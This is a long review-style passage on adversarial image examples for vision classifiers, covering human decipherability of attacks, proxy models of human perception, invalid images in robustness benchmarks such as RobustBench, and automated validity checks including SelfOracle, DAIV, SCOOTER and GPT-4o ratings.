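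Veerabadran and colleagues couldn't detect a reliably strong benefit from the blurring layer, which might be expected to make a network respond more like a person. The earlier paper had suggested that the layer might matter.

An attacker who makes only very faint changes hardly needs a proxy. It would take about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that people choose the target for one particular image 52% of the time instead of 50%, and few attackers would worry about so small an effect. A proxy would be much more useful for large, visible changes that still work when photographed and fool many networks, because people tend to decipher these.

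### Images built from predicted answers

The stand-ins described so far all learned from labelled pictures, not from people's reactions to strange ones. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, trained a stand-in on such reactions and used it while generating images. They wanted digits that different people would read differently, such as a shape that could be a 3 or a 5, so they generated images that one network scored as about equally likely to be either of two digits, or that two networks classified differently.

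When only the networks guided image generation, people often couldn't recognise the images, and their answers were close to random. To prevent this, the researchers used a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits, which turns noise into a picture in small steps. They also showed almost 20,000 generated images to people and asked, "Is this image a digit?" After excluding careless participants, they had 138,000 answers from 276 people, which they used to train a small network to predict what share of people would say yes to each image. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's answers.

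The researchers then added this network to the objective for generating new images, penalizing any image in which it predicted that fewer than roughly 29% of people would see a digit. They later discarded images with a predicted share below 50%. An attacker would instead want images that people can't decipher, but the example shows that a program trained on human answers can steer image generation.

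Wei and colleagues then collected 116,715 answers from 246 people who named the digit in each image. For close to 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary digits may still be poor at predicting how much people will disagree about the generated images. One network classified 98.2% of ordinary digits correctly, but its uncertainty about the generated images had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with how much people's answers varied. After the researchers trained it on some of those answers, the correlation on other images rose to 0.74.

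The researchers also had 18 people each name about 500 digits in the laboratory, and trained a separate network on each person's answers. They then paired people up and generated images designed to make each partner see a different digit. The share of images on which partners split between the two intended digits was only 3 percentage points higher than for the earlier images. When partners did split, the share of cases in which each saw the digit intended for them rose by about 12%.

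The approach may extend beyond digits. Wei and colleagues got similar results with photographs from nine classes, and *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies it to facial expressions, using 1,678 images and 22,450 answers from 66 people. But neither paper tries to hide a machine's label from people. To do that, an attacker would need a proxy trained on answers to a different question, "Which of these labels did the machine choose?" The digit work used about a quarter of a million usable answers for ten labels and tiny grey images. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and the answers would also depend on which foils people saw.

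### The search finds the proxy's mistakes

A proxy that usually predicts well whether people can decipher an image may still fail when an attacker builds it into the objective. The search looks for images that the proxy predicts will be hard to decipher. An image can meet that goal because people do find it hard to decipher or because the proxy is wrong about it. The objective doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the search will produce whichever kind of image is easier to find.

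The model with two pixels that match in every ordinary picture shows how this can happen. Suppose people's tendency to guess "9" follows the even weights of 0.5 and 0.5, while the proxy has the uneven weights of 3 and −2. The proxy agrees with people on every ordinary picture, but now the attacker tries to lower its score:

- Lowering both pixels by ε reduces the proxy's score by ε and people's tendency to guess "9" by ε.
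- Lowering the first pixel by ε and raising the second by ε reduces the proxy's score by 5ε and has no effect on people.

The search will choose the second change because it appears to work five times as well. The finished image fools both the target and proxy models, but people can decipher it as easily as before.

Something like this happened when Golan and colleagues paired discriminative models. Each model predicted people's answers to ordinary digits well, but the search still found images in which the model confidently detected a digit that nobody could see. This happened even with a model that had also been trained on varied non-digit images so that it would detect nothing when no digit was present.

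Some of the proxy's mistakes are harmless to an attacker. If the proxy predicts that people will see a 7 and they see only noise, they still can't guess that the machine labelled the image a 3. The attack suffers when the proxy predicts that people will miss the machine's label but they can see it. This is more likely when the image contains recognisable features of the label, as images that fool many networks often do. So the proxy is most likely to make this mistake on the images for which it would be most useful.

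An attacker can make the proxy harder to exploit. Adversarially trained networks are a natural choice, since image changes that alter their outputs often alter what people see. Using several proxies also helps, because the search then has to find a mistake they share. The attacker can also show the finished images to people, train the proxy on the ones it got wrong and run the search again. Wei and colleagues propose a similar loop to improve their models. But every round needs new human answers, and the next search can still exploit any mistakes that remain.

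### Asking people during the search

Zhou and Firestone suggested that people might help with "further refining" attacks, and one way to do that is to drop the proxy and put people's own answers inside the search. An ordinary attack may consult the network thousands of times for one image, far too often to ask a person at each step. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, got around this with an evolutionary method that needs no gradients or numerical scores from people:

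1. The program generates a small group of altered pictures.
2. A person picks the ones that look most like the original.
3. The program generates the next group from a distribution shifted towards those picks.

The method worked with groups of at most 20 pictures and at most 200 rounds, and each person answered only about ten questions. It found misclassified digits, small photographs and traffic signs, including some that fooled networks trained to resist small changes. People largely agreed about which pictures looked closest to the original, and their choices were not always the pictures with the smallest total pixel change.

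This protects the source label, but Salamati and colleagues didn't test whether people could guess the machine's answer. That would require many more human answers, because one person can say which of 20 pictures looks most like the original, but it takes many people to tell whether a label is chosen more often than chance. With ten rounds of 20 candidates and 200 answers per candidate, one finished image would need 40,000 answers.

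An attacker could save money by collecting only ten answers per candidate, which brings the total down to 2,000, but the scores would then be very noisy. If people chose between two labels and were guessing on all 20 candidates, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one candidate got two or fewer matches out of ten. The search would treat that candidate as a rejected image, even though its low score was due to chance. So the attacker would still have to test the final image on a new group of people.

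Because this search uses people's own answers instead of a proxy's, it can't exploit a proxy's errors about people. But it requires more human validation, and at an earlier stage.

### What if the proxy were perfect?

If a proxy could predict without mistakes what people see in any image, an attacker could use it instead of human checks. But a defender might also be able to use it in place of the vulnerable network. If an attacker altered a 4 so that people still saw a 4, the proxy would also answer 4, so no image of this kind would fool it. On this argument, human checks on adversarial images would become unnecessary only when people could also remove the vulnerability.

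An attacker could use a proxy that predicts only whether people would agree with the machine's label, without naming what they see. A theorem in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) limits how much easier this makes the task. The theorem concerns detectors, which are classifiers that can reject a picture instead of labeling it. It assumes a detector that labels ordinary pictures correctly and, for any picture altered by up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. A network combined with a perfect yes-or-no proxy would be such a detector, provided that the network labels ordinary pictures correctly and that people would still give a picture its original label after any change of up to ε.

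Tramèr shows how to turn the detector into a classifier that always answers, and gets the label right for changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search every picture within ε/2 of the altered one for a picture that the detector accepts.
3. Use the label that the detector gives to that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any other picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the answer is still correct.

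The theorem helps identify exaggerated claims. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely. Any claim that a program can reliably tell which adversarial images people would disagree with deserves the same suspicion.

The argument does not apply to programs that are too slow. Searching every picture within ε/2 is infeasible for a large neural network, so Tramèr's classifier is possible in theory but could not run in a car. A perfect proxy could also be too slow. If it took one minute per image, it could check 10,000 images in a week on one computer, which is fast enough for a laboratory but not for a vehicle that has to react to a stop sign. Researchers could then stop asking people about their test images, but the cars would remain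 vulnerable.

This exception is real, but it may be of little practical use, since a perfect but slow proxy would also be a breakthrough. Tramèr notes that nobody knows how to make a model more robust by letting it run slowly, and that the evidence suggests a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing power does.

The argument also applies only when people's answer is the right one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* gives the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where a model should give the correct answer rather than the one hurried people would give. In such tasks, a model that imitated people perfectly would repeat their mistakes, so the defender would need something other than imitation.

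A more serious problem is that an attacker's proxy only has to be right about the images that one attack produces, which can be very easy. Dujmović and colleagues found no gradient static image that people could decipher to a statistically significant degree, so a "proxy" that always predicts "people can't decipher this" would have matched every one of those results. Because it gives the same answer for every image, it can't classify anything and would do nothing to protect a network. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply either, because the static isn't an altered version of a real picture.

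So human checks could become unnecessary for a particular attack long before anyone builds a robust classifier. Someone would first have to test a random sample of the attack's images on people to show that its output is that uniform. An attack that produces a mixture of decipherable and indecipherable images is harder to validate without people, because its proxy has to tell the two apart. The more varied the images are, the closer the proxy comes to needing the general understanding of human vision that the perfect-proxy argument assumes.

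## What goes wrong when a model is tested on images nobody has checked?

Researchers who test models on adversarial images rarely show those images to anyone. They attack every picture in a labelled test set, keeping each change within a fixed size limit, and measure the share of pictures to which the model still gives the original label, called its *robust accuracy*. This measure is fair only if each attacked picture still shows what it showed before, and researchers usually trust the size limit to ensure this.

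A test image is *valid* if people recognise it as belonging to the task and give it the label the test counts as correct. An attack that turns a handwritten 4 into a recognisable 9 or a smudge produces an invalid image.

### Two scoring errors

If an attack turns a 4 into a 9 and nobody checks the image, the test still uses the label "4". It then marks a model wrong for correctly answering "9", and marks a model right for answering "4" even though that model has missed a change people can plainly see.

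| What people see after the attack | Model's answer | Score in the test | Score by people's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Success | Success |
| 4 | 9 | Failure | Failure |
| 9 | 9 | Failure | Success |
| 9 | 4 | Success | Failure |
| No digit | Any digit | Success or failure | No right answer |

The test can underrate the model by marking correct answers wrong, or overrate it by marking wrong answers right. Source labels alone aren't enough to detect either error.

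Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied models that keep their old answer when they should change it. Let f(x) be the model's answer for a picture x and O(x) the label that people give it, with O(x) = ⊥ if they see nothing they can label. Start from a picture that the model and people label the same way. An *invariance-based adversarial example* is an altered picture x* that meets four conditions:

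- f(x*) = f(x), so the model's answer stays the same.
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), so people's answer changes.
- O(x*) ≠ ⊥, so people still see something they can label.
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the limit.

### Digits that changed within the limit

To find out whether such images exist within the limits researchers use, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits without using any model. They took training digits with a different label, rotated, shifted and resized them to line up with the original, and picked a close match. They then moved each pixel of the original towards the match as far as the limit allowed, which was 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version of the attack was designed to change as few pixels as possible, by any amount, and its successful images differed from the originals by about 26 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand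 in an image editor.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of people gave it the same new label.

| Attack | Digits that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, any amount | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
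| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The researchers then ran several models on the automatically altered images that people now read as a different digit. An undefended network gave the new digit 33% of the time at the 0.3 limit. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. These percentages come from only about 21 images, but all five defended models agreed with people less often than the undefended network in all three versions of the automatic attack. When the researchers trained networks against larger and larger changes, agreement with people fell further.

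They also tested a model whose creators had proved that, for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it away from the correct label. On the 100 digits that the automatic attack had altered at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It gave the label that people now chose only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it covers only the original label. If a change of 0.4 can turn one digit into another, a model guaranteed to keep its answer will mislabel the new digit.

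Ordinary test digits don't reveal the problem because they are clean and centred, and few could be mistaken for another digit. A model can therefore do well on them using crude clues. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in MNIST but presumably wouldn't in handwriting generally.

These experiments show that a model can fail in this way, but not how often it does so in a standard test. Tramèr and colleagues set out to change what people saw, whereas a standard attack is designed to change the model's answer and may alter the digit only by accident.

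### Can a better size limit fix this?

Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph. The total change was 19, by the same measure that Gaziv and colleagues capped at 30. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch clearly visible. A model required to keep the same label after any change of this size would have to label the pineapple image a goldfinch too.

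A cleverer measure of distance might treat the pineapple as a large change and the noise as a small one. Ideally, any two pictures that people label the same would be closer together than any two that they label differently. But anyone who had such a measure could use it to build a perfect classifier, as Tramèr and colleagues prove:

1. Keep one example picture for each label.
2. Measure the distance from a new picture to each example.
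3. Give the new picture the label of the nearest example.

A perfect measure of distance would always place pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. The nearest labelled example would then always give the right label, so finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. Imperfect measures can still be useful, and a small enough limit on changes to a picture should keep most pictures valid under almost any measure.

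### Photographs that no longer fit their labels

The usual limit for CIFAR-10 photographs is 8 levels out of 255, about a tenth of the 0.3 limit for MNIST. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked whether photographs remain valid at this limit. They adversarially trained a large network, which classified 93.68% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it still classified 7,371 correctly, a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

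Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked photographs that the network had got wrong, and rated their confidence as low or high. A photograph counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the source label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 were valid and 727 were not.

For about 280 of the invalid photographs (39%), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these photographs "deceptive" and describe attacks that added features of birds, deer or dogs to pictures of something else. The network's answer matched what most people saw in the altered picture, but the test counted it as an error. The other 440 or so invalid photographs showed no clear object.

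The study was small, and its three raters were the researchers themselves. On average, they correctly named about 64% of the attacked photographs, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions. They also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of the 727 photographs may have been unclear before the attack. But the drop in accuracy was large, and it occurred for all three raters.

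### How to correct a score

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 attacked images right. Raters look at all of them and find that 100 of the 400 failures and 60 of the 600 successes no longer show the source label. Dropping these 160 images leaves 540 successes out of 840, so the score rises from 60% to 64.3%. With other proportions, it can stay the same or fall:

| Invalid among the 400 failures | Invalid among the 600 successes | Corrected score |
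|---|---|---|
| 100 (25%) | 60 (10%) | 540 of 840, or 64.3% |
| 40 (10%) | 60 (10%) | 540 of 900, or 60.0% |
| 20 (5%) | 120 (20%) | 480 of 860, or 55.8% |

The score rises only if invalid images are more common among the failures than among the successes, so raters have to check both.

Dropping an image also discards what people saw in it. In the first row of the table, suppose the model gave the same new answer as people on 40 of the 100 invalid failures, and people saw nothing clear in the other 60. Suppose people also saw a new object in 50 of the 60 invalid successes and nothing clear in the other 10. If we score the model against people's answers and drop only the 70 unclear images, it has 540 + 40 = 580 successes out of 930, or 62.4%. This score better measures how well the model agrees with people, but it requires raters to agree on what each altered image shows.

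Bartoldson and colleagues dropped their 727 invalid photographs, which raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273). This correction could only raise the score, because they never rated the 7,371 images the network got right. About 28% of those would also have to be invalid to cancel the gain, which seems unlikely. If 5% were invalid, the score would be 78.6%.

A more serious reason to think 79.49% is too high is that the researchers rated only one attacked version of each photograph. Under robust accuracy, a model fails on a photograph if *any* allowed change fools it, and a milder change might also have fooled the network while leaving the object visible. If that were true for all 727 photographs, they would all still count as failures and the score would stay at 73.71%. If it were true for none, they would all count as successes and the score would be 80.98%. Researchers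 could narrow this range by attacking the same photographs again with smaller limits and showing the results to people.

### How high could a score go?

A model could score 100% only by naming objects that people can no longer see. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the attacked photographs, assuming they correctly named all 7,371 that the network got right. The network scored 73.71%, about four-fifths of that estimate. The human estimate rises to 96.46% when the invalid photographs are excluded.

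They also estimated a limit without using people. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted this formula for the loss L of a network with N weights trained on D pictures:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

As the network and its training set grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave only E. For ideal training data, they put E at 0.48. They convert a loss into an accuracy with a straight line:

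accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With L = 0.48, this gives 89.8%, close to the human estimate. However, a more complicated version of their formula puts E at 0.52, which would give 86.8%. Both numbers depend on extending a curve far beyond any network the researchers trained. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips from 2024.

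The 90% ceiling set by the human score also depends on which model is attacked. This attack targeted one network, and the researchers note that people might do worse on images designed to fool them. A model that saw exactly as people do would be fooled by the same images, so attacking it could produce many more images that people misread. The highest score a model could reach might therefore fall as models came closer to human vision.

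### Where the leaderboards stand in 2026

RobustBench, the most widely used ranking of robust image models, ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first for CIFAR-10 at the 8-level limit. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. RobustBench still lists the network's score as 73.71%, without correcting for invalid images.

The runner-up is a modified version of the same network called MeanSparse. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a different attack brought it down to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it by the lower figure. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses AutoAttack scores alone and therefore puts MeanSparse first. He gives these top scores for RobustBench's four main rankings:

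| Photographs | Limit on the change | Best score under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per pixel value | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8 levels per pixel value | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels per pixel value | 62.12% |

Human checks could change which model ranks first. In the collection, whose newest model Bunzel dates to 2024, the top two CIFAR-10 models are 1.6 points apart under AutoAttack, and dropping invalid images changed the score of one of them by 5.8 points. However, the two networks are closely related and may well produce similar numbers of invalid images, in which case their order might stay the same.

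### When is it reasonable to skip the checks?

According to the paper *RobustBench*, the ranking is meant to measure robustness as accurately as possible with a reasonable amount of computation. An automatic test lets any laboratory repeat a result and compare models by the same procedure. Human checks would be expensive because each model needs its own attacked images. Having three people label each of 10,000 images for all 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking would take 2.94 million labels, though checking a sample would take far fewer.

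Invalid images are probably not equally common for every model, so comparing models on unchecked images may be unfair. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks changed what people saw, while attacks on an ordinary network did not. An unchecked test may therefore most heavily penalize the models whose perception is most like people's.

Skipping checks is easier to justify when invalid images are rare, and how rare they are depends on how much the attack changes the image. The figures for 16, 25 and 32 levels below come from earlier studies that Tramèr and colleagues cite.

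| Largest change, in levels out of about 255 | Pictures | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Photographs | 52% chose the copy altered towards the target |
| 8 | CIFAR-10 | 727 of one robust network's 2,629 failures were invalid |
| 16 | ImageNet | A cat took on the look of a shower curtain |
| 25 | CIFAR-10 | Changes reliably fooled people |
| 32 | CIFAR-10 | Changes could blend one class into another |
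| 77 (0.3 on MNIST) | Digits | 21% to 26% became a new digit |
| 102 (0.4 on MNIST) | Digits | 37% to 88% became a new digit |

For photographs, skipping the checks is probably safe up to about 4 levels, the limit in the ImageNet ranking. On a picture with 150,528 values, changing every value by 4 levels totals about 6, a fifth of the limit at which Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers. The CIFAR-10 ranking with a total limit of 0.5 is probably safe too, since changing every value by 8 levels on those small pictures would total about 1.7. But neither ranking has had a direct test on people like the one Bartoldson and colleagues ran.

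With a perturbation limit of 8 levels, an unchecked test can still separate a weak model from a strong one, but it can't reliably rank the best models or show how close they are to human performance. With a limit of 16 levels or more, or 0.3 for MNIST digits, a score is hard to interpret until people have looked at the images. Small limits avoid most of these problems, but they also exclude the visible changes an attacker would need to fool a car's camera.

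## How well can software stand in for human raters?

Showing every attacked image to people is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the checking. A program that sorts finished images has one advantage over a program that stands in for people during the attack: the attack wasn't optimized to exploit its mistakes. But it can still measure the wrong thing, and most of these programs don't measure what people see.

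### What the programs measure

The simplest programs compare an altered picture with its original and reject it if the two differ by more than a set amount. A pixel distance adds up the differences between pixel values. A perceptual distance runs both pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal values for each, on the theory that pictures with similar values look alike. Neither method can check a fooling image, because it has no original to compare with.

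No single distance matches human judgement perfectly, so researchers sometimes combine several. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) compared 13 distances with people's judgements of which test images were valid. Both pixel-level and network-based distances helped, and most of the 13 added information that the others lacked.

Other programs judge an image without comparing it to the original. They learn what a model's training images look like and reject anything unfamiliar. The newest approach is to ask a vision-language model what the picture shows or whether someone has edited it.

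### Two programs that look for unfamiliar images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared two familiarity checks, DAIV and SelfOracle, with the judgements of 220 people. Both use a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a second, trained with it, tries to rebuild the picture from that list. Because the two networks learn only from the training images, they usually rebuild similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly.

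SelfOracle measures the difference between a picture x and its rebuilt version x̂, and rejects the picture if

‖x − x̂‖ > t

Riccio and Tonella used a curve fitted to the errors on the training images to choose a threshold t that should reject only 0.01% of those images.

DAIV's autoencoder produces a range of likely values for each pixel, and DAIV scores how well the picture fits those ranges. It picks the threshold that best separates the task's own pictures from a second collection that doesn't belong to the task. For handwritten digits, the second collection was pictures of clothing, and for ImageNet it was celebrity faces.

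The test images came from five programs that try to make a classifier fail. Riccio and Tonella collected 100 images per program for MNIST digits and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each was supposed to show a 5. Four of the programs also made 20 ImageNet pictures each, all supposed to show a pizza. Two people looked at each image and either chose a label or said it didn't belong to the task.

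On average, the two checks passed 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but 78% is less impressive than it sounds. People recognised most of the images as belonging to the task, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them even more often. Their published counts cover 914 images on which the two people agreed:

| | DAIV | SelfOracle | Passing everything |
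|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognisable images rejected | 40 of 95 | 29 of 95 | 0 of 95 |
| Recognisable images wrongly rejected | 216 of 819 | 107 of 819 | 0 of 819 |
| Agreement with people | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

SelfOracle agreed with people on 81.1% of the images. Chance alone would produce 77.8% agreement, given the number of images SelfOracle passed and the number that people recognised. κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore 0.033 / 0.222, or about 0.15. Perfect agreement would score 1.

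The 29 images that SelfOracle correctly rejected are weak evidence that it works. All were house numbers made by DeepJanus, a program that redraws digits as black-and-white outlines. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 DeepJanus house numbers in the comparison, including 46 that people could read. It rejected none of the other 65 unrecognisable images, while DAIV rejected ten of them.

The checks made different mistakes on different tasks. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so both checks rejected many digits that had a little noise behind them but that people could easily read. Both checks also passed all 18 of the digits from the program DeepXplore that people couldn't recognise. DeepXplore can brighten or darken a picture until it is almost uniformly white or black, and an autoencoder can presumably rebuild a nearly blank picture very well.

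On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image. Their autoencoders had learned so many textures and edges from the dataset's photographs that they could rebuild almost any picture, including scenes that people called meaningless. DAIV's celebrity faces helped little because they share many of those textures and edges.

### A familiar image can have the wrong label

Even a perfect familiarity check would miss a 5 that an attack has turned into a good 1. There are plenty of 1s in the training set, and neither check looks at the label that the test expects. Riccio and Tonella's results for house numbers show how often this can happen:

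| Program | How it changes the image | Passed by SelfOracle | Recognised by people as a house number | Of those, still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Adds patches or changes the lighting | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Adds faint noise | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Alters the code from which a generative model draws the image | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Alters the early stages of a generative model | 100% | 81% | 46% |
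| DeepJanus | Moves the points of an outline drawing | 1% | 61% | 9% |

SelfOracle accepted all of Sinvad's house-number images. The two human raters agreed on 74 of them and recognised 67 of those, but only about six of the 67 still showed a 5. A tester who trusted SelfOracle would have counted all 74 as classifier errors.

These figures may be too favourable to the programs that made the images, because Riccio and Tonella dropped any image the two people disagreed about. That removed more than a quarter of the house-number images, and people tend to disagree about the least clear images.

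A later study left out automatic checks of this kind because they ignore the label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used 364 people instead. They compared three kinds of generative model, including a diffusion model, which they altered in smaller or larger steps until a classifier gave the wrong answer. These are the diffusion model's results with the larger steps:

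| Task | Images the classifier got "wrong" | Recognised by both people | Also kept the expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only 162 of the 429 apparent errors remained after both checks. That share ranged from 4% for house numbers to 86% for pizzas, so a tester couldn't measure it once and apply the same correction everywhere.

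### How SCOOTER recruits and tests its raters

Comparing software with people is only useful if the human answers are reliable. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) describes a detailed procedure for collecting such answers. The paper covers *unrestricted* attacks, which have no limit ε on pixel changes and can recolour a wall or redraw a background. Their inventors often claim that people won't notice the changes.

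Raters go through four steps:

1. They sign up through Prolific, which filters out people who report being colour-blind or not fluent in English.
2. They look for digits in five patterns of coloured dots, and a single mistake disqualifies them.
3. They read instructions about what counts as a modified picture, then pick out the modified picture in six pairs. They have to get at least five right.
4. They rate 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks. Fazlija and colleagues discard anyone who fails two of the checks.

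Across six experiments, 346 people completed the study and 246 failed one of the tests. The colour test removed 104 people who had told Prolific that they weren't colour-blind. Some were probably just inattentive, since many never chose "I don't see a digit" for the pattern that had none.

Each rating runs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". An attack counts as imperceptible if the average ratings of altered pictures x′ and real pictures x are close enough:

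|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ 0.2

where R is a person's rating. The limit of 0.2 comes from simulations in which Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 50 raters from their first three experiments. The average rating of the *same kind* of real photographs could shift by almost that much from one group to another.

Finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the two averages are within 0.2 of each other, just as it didn't show that people were guessing about the gradient static. SCOOTER therefore uses an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the gap is larger than 0.2. An attack passes only if the data rule out a gap that large in either direction.

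Fazlija and colleagues used six attacks to turn 2,966 carefully chosen ImageNet photographs into 6,924 images that fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They then collected 34,600 human ratings, half of them for real photographs, and all six attacks failed with the human raters. They also asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to rate every picture on the same scale, using instructions based on the ones for people.

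| Attack | Photographs on which it fooled the network | People's average, altered | People's average, real | GPT-4o's average, altered | Altered pictures that GPT-4o rated below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (shifts all the colours) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 | 89% |
| cAdv (recolours regions) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF (recolours objects and backgrounds) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 | 95% |
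| DiffAttack (diffusion model) | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 | 89% |
| AdvPP (diffusion model) | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA (diffusion model) | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 61% |

AdvPP had the smallest gap between real and altered pictures, at 1.1 points, which is still more than five times the limit. People also became less sure about real photographs when the altered ones were more convincing. With AdvPP and ACA, they rated real photographs lower and spent longer on each picture.

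The conditions made the changes easier to notice. People knew they were looking for edits, had just practised finding them and could earn a place on a leaderboard. The network was also unusually hard to fool, so the attacks may have needed larger changes. Someone glancing at one of these pictures online might not notice anything wrong.

### Where GPT-4o and the automatic scores went wrong

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs and usually recognised the colour attacks and DiffAttack. It did much worse on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot. On average, people rated the AdvPP pictures on the "modified" side of the scale, while GPT-4o rated them on the "real" side.

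GPT-4o's mistakes are more serious than its overall accuracy suggests. It failed to give a negative rating to about 1,090 of the altered pictures, or 16%. Two attacks, AdvPP and ACA, made 22% of the altered pictures but about 60% of the ones it missed. Anyone using GPT-4o to find convincing pictures would therefore select a large share of its mistakes.

Software is appealing because it costs less than human raters. Using it to rate as many as 2,966 altered pictures cost less than $5, compared with about £215 for a SCOOTER study with 50 people. On their project page, Fazlija and colleagues recommend the software only as a first test because it reliably flags just four of the six attacks. They call human evaluation "still essential".

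They also tried seven automatic scores that researchers use to judge generated images. These compare whole collections of pictures, so they can rank attacks but can't sort individual images. One of them, the Fréchet distance, uses a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then compares the average and spread of those numbers in the two collections. If each picture produced just one number, the distance would be

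(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations.

The combined scores ranked the six attacks in almost the opposite order to people's ratings of the altered pictures, with a rank correlation of −0.83. NCF came first on the combined scores, although people found its pictures the most obviously altered. GPT-4o's average ratings agreed better with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

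Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that such scores don't match human perception. But the way the attacks were compared may also have distorted the scores. Each attack's collection contained only the altered photographs that fooled the network, about 2,700 for NCF and about 240 for AdvPP. However good the alterations are, a collection of 240 pictures will differ from the full set of 2,966 photographs partly because most of the subjects are missing. The Fréchet distance did tend to be smaller for attacks that succeeded more often. Comparing the attacks on the same photographs would show how much of the reversal is due to the missing subjects.

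### Looking altered is different from being decipherable

SCOOTER's raters judged whether an image looked altered, not what label they thought the machine had given it. A speckled 4 can look altered even if people can't tell what that label was. If the 4 has instead been changed into a neat 9, it may look unaltered, though people would probably guess that the label was 9.

So SCOOTER ratings, whether low or high, don't show whether people can decipher an image. They also don't show whether people still recognised the original object, which matters most for ACA because it often produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original photograph.

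The existing images could still help answer the original question. Researchers could show them to new raters, along with the machine's label and a few foils, then ask GPT-4o or a newer model to predict the raters' answers. This would directly test whether software can identify which images people can decipher, which none of the comparisons so far has done.

### Vision-language models as judges in 2026

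Researchers already use vision-language models to check test material. *VTK-Bench* (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B to check that automatically generated questions had the expected answers. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to verify the design of 800 generated images.

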